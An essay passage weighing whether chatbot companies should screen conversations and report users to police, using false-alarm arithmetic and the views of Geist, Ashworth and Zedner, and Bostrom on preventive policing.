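Reporting more people means reporting more innocent people, and with a popular chatbot, that number is large. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose that 100 of them are planning an attack, and that a screening system detects 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others.

The system finds 99 planners and misses one. It also flags about 12,000 innocent people, so only one flagged user in about 122 is planning anything. A better or worse rate of false alarms changes the result a great deal:

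| False alarms | Innocent people flagged | Planners found | Share of flagged users who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 99 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 99 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 99 | 7.6% |

Even the middle row assumes a remarkably accurate system, one that misjudges one user in 100,000, although many people write crime novels, make dark jokes or vent about their boss. The calculation also covers only a single week. If the system flagged different innocent people every week, it would flag more than 600,000 in a year.

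A second check by human reviewers could make the problem manageable. If they cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and flagged 90 percent of the planners, they would pass on about 120 innocent people and 89 planners, and the police could reasonably look into all of them. But the reviewers would have to be very accurate with only a conversation to judge from. Human reviewers considered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's case and decided not to call the police.

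How police respond to reports matters as much as how many they receive. Stopping dozens of massacres might justify twelve thousand police conversations with worried or embarrassed people around the world, but not twelve thousand dawn raids, some of which would probably end in someone's death.

Rarer attackers are even harder to find this way. If only one of the 1.2 billion users were trying to start an epidemic, the same system would flag 12,000 innocent people to find him. Screening for unusual technical knowledge might narrow the search, but it would also flag many innocent biologists.

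None of this works on a model that someone downloads and runs privately. The Canadian bill would not cover such a model, because it defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and is publicly accessible. If commercial chatbots became known for reporting people to the police, the most careful planners would have the strongest reason to switch to private models. Screening would then catch mostly impulsive or careless people, which is worthwhile but protects less against a catastrophe.

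### The case against acting too early

Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that lower thresholds for reporting users to the police would encourage companies to watch users more closely and expose innocent people to investigation. The same standard could spread to email, text messages and stored documents. Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their criteria for reporting users and yearly figures on the reports they make. Outsiders could also use those figures to replace some of the assumptions in the screening calculation.

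The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that mandatory reporting is a last resort, and that safer design could prevent some dangerous situations. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects even to the Canadian bill, which has no explicit reporting duty for chatbots. It argues that vague obligations and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to monitor chats and report people to be safe. This is a drawback of deterring companies, since one that fears a fine for missing an attacker but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent user will report too many people.

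*Preventive Justice* (2014), by the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, is the fullest treatment of the general problem. They accept that a state has a duty to protect people from serious harm and must sometimes act before that harm happens. But they think it also owes people respect as responsible agents, who can decide not to do what they have been considering. A broad preparatory offence can punish somebody who would have changed his mind.

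Ashworth and Zedner doubt that anyone can predict dangerousness reliably. If the state detains a man who would never have attacked anybody, the mistake is hard to see because the absence of an attack looks like success. They are also wary of orders that restrict a person's life as heavily as a criminal sentence but without the protections of a criminal trial. They want the state to show that a preventive measure is necessary, to choose the least restrictive one that will work, and to let independent courts review it regularly.

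Giving suspects a chance to change their minds also has practical value, because someone who can still avoid a long sentence has a reason to stop. But someone with a finished pathogen may need only a moment to release it, so the police can't give him as much time as they might give someone who has just started reading about explosives.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would follow if a technology let a small group kill billions of people. Punishment would not stop what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, and police who caught nine plots in ten would only delay the disaster. A state would need the ability to intercept almost every dangerous act before it succeeded. Bostrom calls this preventive policing, and thinks it might require watching nearly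 everybody nearly all the time.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, a human officer reviews the feed and decides whether to intervene. This surveillance would extend to people running AI models privately, because it monitors the person rather than an account.

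Bostrom recognises that such a system could help a tyrant crush all opposition, and he does not recommend building it now. He argues that the ability to set one up quickly might be valuable if a sufficiently dangerous technology appeared. His case depends on whether such a technology is possible and whether anything milder would control it. If neither is clear, people would risk permanent tyranny to protect themselves from something that might not exist.

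False alarms would be a problem here too. If software monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each day, officers would have to investigate 80,000 innocent people every day. With enough staff, they could probably manage that, but everyone would have to live with being watched.

Ashworth and Zedner's tests do not rule out severe measures against a danger of this size, but they require the state to try less intrusive ones first if those would work. One such measure is screening every order for synthetic DNA, which affects a few laboratories and their customers instead of the whole population.
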